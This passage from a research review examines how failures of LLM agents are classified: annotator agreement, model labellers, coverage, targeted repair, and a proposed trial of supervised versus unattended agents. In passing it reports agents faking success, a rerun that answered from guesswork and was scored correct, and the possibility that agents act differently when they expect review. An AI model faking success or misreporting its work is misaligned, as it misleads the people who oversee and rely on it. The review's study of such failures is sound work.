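2. **Merging and splitting.** Li and colleagues merged labels that named the same mechanism. They split failures that looked alike but differed in their cause, their diagnostic signs or their repair. In their study of public incidents, Wang and colleagues separated "no timely intervention" from "intervention or handoff failure" because the users in the two groups could have done different things.
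3. **Freezing the codebook.** Li and colleagues tried their draft on GitHub failures and added a type only when several cases fitted nothing on the list. After each change they went back and relabelled the earlier cases. They froze the definitions once this stopped turning up new mechanisms.
4. **Independent double coding.** A second annotator labels some of the cases without seeing the first annotator's labels.
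5. **Adjudication.** The annotators discuss their disagreements, or a third person decides.

Written rules seem to improve agreement a good deal. In a pilot, Li and colleagues got a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of only about 0.3 to 0.4, largely because annotators interpreted the fine-grained categories and their boundaries differently. After the team rewrote the rules, a second person labelled 150 GitHub failures and reached a kappa of 0.65 for the type of failure. That person had practised on a separate set of cases, so some of the gain may come from shared habits that aren't in the written rules.

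Kappa measures agreement before adjudication, whereas the published counts normally use the adjudicated labels. Those labels are probably better, but kappa doesn't measure how much better. Adjudication can also remove the hardest cases. Rahman and colleagues had a third annotator settle disputes about the first mistake in a run and discarded the few runs that remained unresolved.

### Agreement by what is being labelled

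Three more datasets are useful for comparison. In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) labelled thousands of coding-agent runs, some of which Rahman and colleagues later reused. In *BenchTrace*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had two models label failures in six kinds of task, including text adventure games and online shopping. In *Annotrace*, Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) describe a tool for labelling runs step by step and test it on a handful of runs.

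| What the annotators decided | Study | Annotators | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether to include an incident, and if not, why | Wang and colleagues, on incidents | People | 0.85 |
| Whether a run contains a mistake | Rahman and colleagues | People | 0.77 |
| Which step was the first mistake | Rahman and colleagues | People | 0.73 |
| Which step set off the failure | *CodeTracer* | People | 0.73 |
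| Agent, outside conditions or both (GitHub) | Li and colleagues | People | 0.71 |
| One of 65 types (GitHub) | Li and colleagues | People | 0.65 |
| One of 7 categories | Wang and colleagues, on HORIZON | People | 0.61 |
| One of 10 families | Rahman and colleagues | Models | 0.66 |
| One of 88 categories | Rahman and colleagues | Models | 0.30 |
| One of 4 to 15 modes, depending on the task | *BenchTrace* | Models | 0.23 to 0.64 |

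Rahman and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence that finer labels are less reliable, because they had the same two models label the same mistakes by family and by single category. Kappa was 0.66 for families but only 0.30 for single categories, so they draw no conclusions from single categories. People had already marked the mistakes, so the models didn't have to find them. Kappa was 0.64 for whether a mistake was new or followed from an earlier one. It was 0.81 for whether the mistake fell in the first, middle or last third of the run, which is lower than one might expect for a question that needs only a step number and some arithmetic.

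Other results fit the pattern less well. For GitHub failures, agreement between the two annotators falls slightly as the number of options grows: 0.71 for the source (three options), 0.69 for the stage (five), 0.67 for the capability (six) and 0.65 for the type (65). With 150 cases, these differences are small enough to be noise. For 80 failures taken from papers, agreement was higher on the type (0.72) than on the stage (0.61). Perhaps the annotators could usually find the mechanism stated in the paper but had to infer the stage at which it entered.

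The number of labels doesn't explain the *BenchTrace* results either. The two models reached 0.53 on simulated science experiments, which had 15 failure modes, but only 0.30 on text adventure games, which had six. Huang and colleagues attribute the low scores on two of the tasks to more complex taxonomies. For the adventure games, overlapping definitions look like a better explanation. A "loop" is repeating the same action in the same room without making progress, and "feedback blindness" is repeating an action after a negative response. An agent that tries a locked door three times fits both, although they belong to different classes, strategy and operation.

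The *BenchTrace* scores also leave out some disagreement. Huang and colleagues compared labels only where both models had marked a failure as a main cause and placed it in largely the same steps. If only one model marked a failure, the kappa for failure modes doesn't reflect that disagreement.

Several of these numbers come from small samples. HORIZON's kappa of 0.61 comes from 40 runs. If chance agreement was 30%, the two experts agreed on about 29 of the 40, and the margin of error would put kappa between roughly 0.4 and 0.8. In the *Annotrace* test, two models agreed on 20 of 22 answers, for a kappa of 0.82. One more disagreement would have cut it to about 0.73.

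Annotators who agree closely within one study may still disagree with those in another. *CodeTracer* and Rahman and colleagues both report agreement of 0.73 on locating the decisive step, but they define that step differently. The *CodeTracer* annotators had a reference solution and traced back from the failed test to the earliest decision responsible. Rahman and colleagues judged each step only on what the agent knew at the time. A reasonable guess that turned out badly could therefore be the decisive step under the first definition but not count as a mistake under the second.

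Annotators' labels can also depend on what counts as one step. In a run from *Annotrace*, one agent asks another whether Bill McCutcheon is an actor. The second agent reasons that he is a "software engineer", then answers "yes", which is correct. An annotator who treats the whole reply as one step would probably mark it correct, while one who labels each cycle of reasoning and searching would find the mistake.

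### People, models and shared mistakes

When a person and a model label the same failures, they sometimes agree more closely than two people do. For HORIZON, agreement was 0.84 between the model and one expert, but 0.61 between the two experts. For types of GitHub failure, Li and colleagues report agreement of 0.81 between their main annotator and DeepSeek-V3.1, and 0.65 between two people.

The models aren't necessarily more reliable than a second expert. HORIZON's model may have matched one expert's reading of the categories, whether or not that reading was right, and the published score doesn't show how well it matched the other expert's. In the GitHub study, software that included a language model suggested labels to the main annotator, which may have biased that person's choices towards a model's. The second person saw no model output. Li and colleagues treat the human–model score as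 supporting evidence only, which seems right. For failures taken from papers, the human–human and human–model scores were both 0.72.

Agreement between two models is the hardest kind to interpret. Two copies of one model, set to always give their most probable answer, would agree almost perfectly but be no more accurate than one copy. Rahman and colleagues used two Gemini models, which probably share much of their training and therefore misread some of the same cases. If so, the 0.66 for families overstates how reliable the labels are. The 0.30 for single categories is harder to dismiss, because shared misreadings would have raised it.

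Low agreement between models doesn't prove that a taxonomy is unusable, either, because one of the models may be a poor annotator. *BenchTrace* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two trained people might have applied the same definitions more consistently. Huang and colleagues had a human expert settle the models' conflicts over the main failures, so their final labels should be better than you would expect from the kappas.

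### Labelling from signals instead of transcripts

Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two models that labelled conversations for Potts and Sudhof, agreed far more when they couldn't see the conversations. They labelled 10,000 conversations under three conditions. In the first, they chose labels directly from the transcript. In the second, they saw only the short report of signals that Potts and Sudhof used for their final labels. The report listed the tags that these two models and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had each chosen from a set of 63, and marked the ones all three had chosen. In the third condition, they saw both the report and the transcript.

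| Kappa between the two models | Transcript only | Both | Signals only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether there was a failure, and whether it was visible | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| Archetypes, all decisions pooled | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Archetypes, average of the separate kappas | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| The confidence trap | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| The walkaway | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.81 |
| The drift | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
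| The contradiction unravel | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

When the two models read the transcripts, they gave the same answer about the walkaway, the most common archetype, in only 49% of conversations.

The reports may have improved the labels. Sixty-three narrow questions are easier to answer consistently than one broad one, and combining tags from three models should cancel some of their individual errors. But the design would have raised agreement even if the labels had become no more accurate, because both annotators read the same report. If Opus 4.6 tagged a factual error and GPT-5.4 did not, the report already included that difference when they chose an archetype. In an extreme case, two annotators who saw only the number of messages in each conversation could agree on every label by applying the same rule to that number.

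The disagreement now seems to be over the tags. Kappa averaged 0.47 for the 50 signals about the AI and 0.58 for the 13 about the user. For "factual error", which is central to the confidence trap, it was 0.49, almost the same as the 0.51 for the confidence trap when the models read transcripts. So the jump to 0.92 probably doesn't mean that the models came to agree on which answers were false.

Giving the models the transcript back lowered agreement on most archetypes, as one would expect if they interpreted some of its evidence differently. But agreement on the contradiction unravel rose from 0.54 to 0.65 when the models could see the conversation as well as the signals, apparently because the report had left out something useful.

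Human labels for the same conversations would help settle the matter, but Potts and Sudhof point out that checking a single transcript thoroughly can take extensive research. Without such labels, the 0.81 is best read as a measure of how consistent the last step is. The 0.52 comes closer to measuring how well two models agree about what happened in a conversation.

Potts and Sudhof put more weight on raw agreement, which was 94%, because they study broad patterns and not individual conversations. But raw agreement can be high for a rare label even when annotators disagree about where it applies, and their reasoning holds only if errors in one direction roughly cancel errors in the other. The "over-delivered" signal is one of the less reliable, with 80% raw agreement and a kappa of 0.10, so its 62% rise with Sonnet 4.6 is weak evidence of a change in behaviour.

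### Can a model find the first mistake?

Researchers increasingly leave labelling to models because people can't read thousands of long runs. Rahman and colleagues tested six models on failed runs in which people had marked the first mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on software repair, finding the exact step in 26.8% of runs, and GPT-5.5 did best on terminal tasks, at 32.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 found it in only 7.2% of the software runs. By comparison, a kappa of 0.73 means that the two human annotators made the same choice in at least 73% of cases.

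The models often picked a step close to the marked mistake. GPT-5.5 was within three steps of it in 49% of the software runs and 54% of the terminal runs. That may be close enough for a programmer looking for a bug, but it may not be enough to identify the type of failure, which can change from one step to the next, for example from a bad plan to the invalid command that follows from it.

*CodeTracer* reports a similar weakness in models from 2025. When Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 had to pick out all the wrong steps in a run, they scored 16% to 19% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed steps and false alarms. With *CodeTracer*'s system, which organises the run into a tree of states and changes, they scored 46% to 48%, so part of the problem is how the run is presented.

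Another part may be convention. Rahman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on human labels, and it located first mistakes better than the much larger models did. It may have become better at spotting errors, or it may have learned what these particular annotators count as an error. It also did well on scientific tasks absent from its training, which favours the first explanation but doesn't exclude the second, because the scientific runs were labelled under the same rules.

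Models are better at telling whether a run failed at all, but some overcount failures and others undercount them. Of the 600 software runs in the benchmark, 306 (51%) had failed. Based on the published accuracy figures, GPT-5.5 flagged about 412 runs (69%) and Opus 4.6 about 147 (25%). A researcher who used one model to label chat systems and the other to label agents could find a large difference in failure rates where none existed.

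Long runs are harder to label. On short scientific runs, which averaged 10 steps, the best model found the first mistake 63% of the time, although it was tested on only 38 failed runs. Rahman and colleagues also found larger errors on longer runs within the same kind of task. Labels are therefore probably least accurate on long runs, which matter most for questions about autonomy.

### How mislabelling can create or hide a shift

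An invented example with two of HORIZON's categories, instruction failures and false assumptions, shows the effect of uneven accuracy. Suppose that annotators label 100 failures from short tasks and 100 from long ones. On short tasks, they mistake 10% of each category for the other. On long tasks, they still mislabel 10% of instruction failures, but they label 40% of false assumptions as instruction failures because the assumption is often buried in an early step.

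If each category truly accounts for half of the failures at both lengths, annotators will label 0.9 × 50 + 0.4 × 50 = 65 of the 100 failures on long tasks as instruction failures. The share of instruction failures will appear to rise from 50% on short tasks to 65% on long ones, although the true share is the same. If only 20 of the 100 failures on long tasks are really instruction failures, annotators will label 0.9 × 20 + 0.4 × 80 = 50 that way, and the labels will not show the drop from 50% to 20%.

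| Tasks | True instruction failures | Labelled instruction failures | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 50 | 50 | 0.64 |
| Long, same mix | 50 | 65 | 0.27 |
| Long, different mix | 20 | 50 | 0.16 |

The last column gives the kappa between two annotators with these error rates who make their mistakes independently. The low values for long tasks would be a warning only if researchers calculated kappa separately for each length. Pooling the short tasks with the long tasks of the same mix would give 0.48, which looks like moderate agreement. HORIZON's single kappa of 0.61 could hide a similar difference between short and long tasks. If both annotators made the same mistakes, kappa would be 1 in every row, but the false conclusions would remain.

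Researchers can correct the distortion if they know the error rates. In this example, the labelled share on long tasks equals 0.4 plus half of the true share, so a labelled 65% corresponds to a true 50%, and a labelled 50% to a true 20%. To estimate the error rates, researchers would need a sample of short and long runs with labels they trust. They can realistically get such labels for whether a run failed, since a test can often settle that. It is much harder to get them for whether the failure came from a misread instruction or a false assumption, because two experts may read the same run and still disagree.

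## Does a taxonomy cover new failures and help to fix them?

Annotators can agree perfectly on a useless label, such as the weekday of each failed run. Failure categories are more useful if they also fit new cases, appear more often in failed runs than in successful ones, help people fix the failures, or help predict which runs will fail. Researchers have tested all of these properties, though rarely on the same taxonomy.

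### Coverage

One way to test a taxonomy's coverage is to apply it to cases that another team collected. Li and colleagues matched their 65 failure types with MAST's 14 modes, and 63% of their GitHub episodes and 67% of the failures from papers belonged to types with no counterpart in MAST. They also checked 50 random episodes individually and judged that MAST couldn't express 39 of them, whereas the matching by type had implied 33. The two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50 episodes, a kappa of about 0.3, so the 63% is a rough figure.

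Much of this gap reflects a difference in purpose. Nearly half of the GitHub episodes came from the services and software around the agent, while MAST was meant to describe how models fail when they work together. Conversely, every MAST mode matched at least one of the 65 types, but MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination.

New cases are a harder test, because nobody can adjust a definition to fit them in advance. Li and colleagues froze their taxonomy and then repeated their literature search for July 2025 to September 2026, which produced 69 failures from 12 further studies. Even if the taxonomy covered all 69, about 4% of such failures could still fall outside it, and more could if failures from the same study resemble one another. These cases also come only from papers, so they can't show whether the taxonomy covers the problems that developers now report on GitHub.

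The taxonomy also has general codes for failures that fit no specific type, so almost no failure can fall outside it. Of the GitHub episodes, 6.4% received the general code for outside causes. A stricter measure of coverage would count failures with general codes as misses.

Wang and colleagues looked for public incidents that their search had missed and found 23, all of which fitted the existing failure modes. With so small a sample, up to 12% of missed incidents could still need a new mode. The modes are also broad, which makes it easier for incidents to fit them.

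High coverage can mean just that the categories are vague. A single category, "something went wrong," would cover every failure. Potts and Sudhof put only 10 of about 55,000 conversations with invisible or mixed failures into their catch-all category, the mystery failure. But their most common archetype, the walkaway, is broad enough to include most failures that nobody can explain.

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured coverage in a way that limits this problem. It studied debates in which several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. Annotators described the errors in 200 failed debates in their own words before they saw any labels, so the labels couldn't influence what they looked for. Of these errors, 93.4% matched a specific label and 98.1% matched one of six broad categories,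 which are less specific and so fit more errors. The researchers did the matching themselves, and lenient matching would raise both figures.

The few cases that don't fit a taxonomy can be the most informative. Rahman and colleagues found that 48 of 6,967 mistakes (0.7%) fitted none of their 88 categories. When they examined these 48, they noticed that some agents were faking success, a hazard they had not anticipated.

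Unused categories are harder to interpret. The ten that never occurred in their data include overconfidence, failing to ask for clarification, and failing to reassess after repeated failures. It seems unlikely that agents were never overconfident in some 2,500 runs, so the model that assigned the labels probably recorded such cases under another category, such as "false assumption". Agents on these benchmarks usually have nobody to ask for clarification, which would explain why that category went unused.

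### Comparing failed runs with successful ones

Pitre and colleagues compared their failed debates with 500 that reached the right answer, and found at least one error in 91.2% of the successful debates.

| Error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning error | 35% | 35% |
| Misuse of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Failure to recover or correct | 37% | 94% |
| Faulty consensus or decision | 51% | 93% |
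| Premature consensus, as a specific type | 20% | 71% |
| Persistent wrong framing, as a specific type | 8% | 60% |

A label that is equally common in failed and successful debates doesn't explain why some failed. About half of the debates ended with a wrong answer. Finding a reasoning error would leave the chance of failure at about 50%, because the error is just as likely in a success. Persistent wrong framing appears in 60% of failures and 8% of successes, so finding it would raise the chance of failure to 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.08), or about 88%.

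Reasoning errors may still matter, since a debate can start with one and then fail because no agent corrects it. Pitre and colleagues conclude roughly this, that successful groups differ from failed ones by recovering from their mistakes.

However, they labelled the two groups differently. For failed debates, they told the labelling model to assume a failure and asked it for three to eight tags. For successful ones, they hid the outcome and allowed an empty list. This difference probably inflates the rates for failed debates. The definition of one recovery label also refers to the correct final answer, so a successful debate could hardly receive it.

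Pitre and colleagues made a fairer comparison in the same paper while building an early-warning system. They paired 152 debates that reached the right answer with 152 that reached a wrong answer to the same question, and had a model label them all without being shown the outcomes. The model found premature consensus in 134 of the 304 debates, split nearly evenly between right and wrong. Premature consensus had looked 3.5 times as common in failures, but it hardly distinguished them from successes once the question and the labelling were the same. The comparison did not include persistent wrong framing, so its much larger ratio remains untested.

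Treating every error as a sign of failure can also make predictions less accurate. In *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*, Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict whether attempts at maths problems had succeeded. When models given a list of failure categories had to check the attempt against each one before deciding, their balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on successes and on failures) fell by 0.13 to 0.24. The models found real flaws in successful attempts and wrongly predicted failure.

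### Does a diagnosis lead to a repair?

If an agent fails once and succeeds on a second attempt, the second attempt may have fixed the problem or just gone differently by chance. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample*, tried to separate these possibilities using 536 failed runs by three multi-agent systems on web tasks. Chance was clearly a factor, because when they reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 attempts failed.

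In one failed run, a system had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, but the web pages it retrieved lacked the data. A rerun gave an answer of 30%, with a note that it relied on general historical patterns, and the benchmark scored it as correct. Two other methods produced a response that the rate couldn't be determined, and the benchmark scored both as failures.

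The targeted repair works in four steps.

1. **Record.** Software saves every response that the agents receive from models and tools.
2. **Diagnose.** Rules and a language model look for a step with one of four symptoms adapted from MAST: breaking a constraint, repeating work, leaving an error unresolved, or acting inconsistently with a plan or result.
3. **Replay.** The system restarts and receives the saved responses up to that step, so its earlier history stays the same.
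4. **Intervene.** The software adds an instruction that names the symptom and the evidence for it, and the agents continue with live models and tools.

| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replay to the last step, with a general instruction to recheck it | 1 | 1.3% |
| Replay to a random step, with the same general instruction | 1 | 3.7% |
| Full rerun with general criticism | 3 | 3.7% |
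| Full rerun with a request to reflect on the first answer | 3 | 4.3% |
| Plain full rerun | 3 | 6.9% |
| Replay to a suspicious step, with a specific instruction | 1 | 20.1% |

Targeted repair therefore did much better than rerunning, although it still failed four times out of five. Luan and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show how much the categories contributed, because the winning method chose a better step and also gave a better instruction. Testing the general instruction and a specific but wrong diagnosis, both at the suspicious step, would separate the two effects. Hu and colleagues gave agents hints that helped without naming the type of error, which suggests that location matters a good deal.

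The full reruns may also have been a weak comparison. At least 1,500 attempts produced only 1,021 recorded model calls, fewer than one per attempt, so either the count is incomplete or many reruns did very little. Agents were asked for only an answer and a note on "what evidence would be needed", which may have discouraged them from looking for that evidence. The comparison with a random step is more convincing because both methods used replay.

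Luan and colleagues applied the repair only to runs they knew had failed, and its detector found a suspicious step in all 536. In ordinary use, nobody would know in advance which runs would fail. If most successful runs also contain errors, as in the debates, the detector might interrupt many of them and make some worse.

### Taxonomies that models write and revise

Cemri, who also led the work on MAST, and colleagues propose a separate taxonomy for each system. In their method, AdaMAST, language models read a system's runs and propose categories for the system as a whole, for particular agent roles and for the subject matter. Four models then label fresh runs, and the method revises the categories if the models' labels don't agree well enough. It can merge, add or rename categories later as the system changes. For one maths system, it produced a category for stopping a derivation halfway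 and giving an intermediate value as the answer.

The researchers used the categories to guide the automatic redesign of a system, to prompt an agent to check its own work, and to choose the best of several finished runs.

| Use | Without categories | With MAST | With AdaMAST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Redesigning a system for olympiad problems | 87.9% | 89.5% | 91.9% |
| Self-checks in Claude Code | 64.0% | 67.3% | 70.7% |
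| Self-checks in SWE-agent, another coding agent | 60% | 68% | 70% |
| Choosing among five runs of Terminus 2, a terminal agent | 71.2% | 68.5% | 73.0% |

AdaMAST came first each time, but its lead over MAST was often small. In SWE-agent, the two differed by one problem out of 50, while self-checking with either list beat free-form reflection by a much wider margin. Having some list of failures to look for may therefore matter more than having one made for the system.

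Further tests on choosing among runs suggest that the content of the categories mattered little. On the terminal tasks, the selector scored 73.0% with the categories for those tasks and 74.2% with categories written for olympiad maths. It also scored 73.0% with only 5 of the 44 categories. The selector could also use simple signals, such as the number of error messages, and these seem to account for much of its performance. For redesign, the right categories beat two lists from other subjects by 2.2 and 4.5 percentage points, but the test had only 40 problems.

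There is little evidence that revising the categories helped. During the olympiad experiment, AdaMAST revised them at rounds 29 and 78, and the score jumped at rounds 69 and 89. Cemri and colleagues say this is consistent with a benefit but is not a causal test. In a separate experiment on 30 university-level maths problems, they switched revision off. Categories from only five runs still led to a score of 60%, compared with about 47% without categories.

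Adaptive taxonomies are also unsuitable for measuring a shift in failure types. Among AdaMAST's lists for six subjects, two lists shared on average only 14% of the categories that appeared in either. If researchers generated one list for closely supervised agents and another for unattended ones, they would find "new types" even if the agents failed in the same ways.

### Predicting which run succeeded

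Rahman and colleagues also tested whether Scout, the small model they trained to find first mistakes, could choose among an agent's finished runs. Scout estimated the probability that each run was correct, and they kept the run with the highest estimate. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks with five runs each, this raised success from 81.8% to 90.2%. The much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 84.3% as the selector. Scout's gains were smaller on software repair (75.6% to 78.0%) and biological data analysis (50.1% to 53.2%), perhaps because most of its training runs came from terminal tasks.

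Scout learned from labels that marked each step as correct or incorrect but didn't give the type of mistake. Its success is therefore evidence that locating errors is useful, but it doesn't show that classifying them is. The evidence about locating errors is also indirect, because choosing a run requires only one score for the whole run, and Scout might pick a good run without finding the exact step where the others went wrong.

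A selector that does use failure categories did about as well. Cemri and colleagues tested theirs on what appears to be the same pool of terminal runs, and it raised the success rate from the same 81.8% to 89.9%. That was the highest possible score in their data, because no run succeeded on the remaining tasks. Scout's 90.2% is slightly higher, so the two teams must have counted something differently. Because both methods reached the limit, these runs can't show whether naming the type of error adds anything to finding it.

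The early-warning system that Pitre and colleagues built tries to predict whether a particular error will begin in the next round, using only the agents' answers and stated confidence. For premature consensus, it reached an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.70 for a simple model based on the round number and whether the agents disagreed. But premature consensus was about as common in debates that reached the right answer as in those that reached a wrong one, so predicting it does little to predict failure.

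### A direct test of autonomy

A direct test would give the same model the same tasks, tools and permissions in every run. The only difference would be when a person steps in. The test could assign runs at random to four conditions.

| Condition | What happens during the run |
| --- | --- |
| Close supervision | A person must approve every action that changes something |
| Periodic review | The agent pauses every ten steps, and a person can correct or stop it |
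| Automatic approval | The agent pauses every ten steps and always receives approval |
| Unattended | A person sees only the final result |

Automatic approval would separate the effect of pausing an agent for review from the effect of the review itself. If an agent makes different mistakes with automatic approval than when unattended, the pauses or the expectation of review must have changed its behaviour. Differences between automatic approval and periodic review would come from what the reviewers do, including any mistakes they introduce. To reduce the effect of luck, researchers could replay the same recorded opening in every condition, as Luan and colleagues did for repairs.

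The codebook should classify failures by cause rather than by symptom. Researchers would develop it on pilot runs from all four conditions and then freeze it. It should include an "other" category, and the researchers should report how often annotators use that category.

Annotators would label successful and failed runs under the same instructions, without knowing the condition or the outcome. A reviewer's comments would reveal the condition, so researchers could cut every run into ten-step excerpts that end just before a pause would occur, remove any messages from reviewers, and show each excerpt with the original request. Excerpts would make slow drift harder to see, so a second group of annotators could read whole runs. Researchers should calculate annotator agreement separately for each condition.

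For each mistake, researchers would also record whether anyone noticed it, how many steps passed before they did, whether the action was completed, and whether anyone could undo it. If unattended runs produced a recurring failure that fitted only the category "other", that would be evidence of a new type. If each cause still accounted for the same share of failures but more of the damage became permanent, autonomy would have changed only the form of the failures. Researchers would report failure rates per run and per step alongside these shares.

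Such a test would need about 350 failures per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in one cause from 30% to 40% of failures. If half of the runs fail, that means about 700 runs per condition. Repeated runs of the same task would increase the number needed, as would labelling errors. If annotators recognised the cause in 80% of the failures where it was present, and ruled it out in 80% of those where it was absent, the ten-point rise would appear as six points, and the test would need about 1,050 failures per condition.
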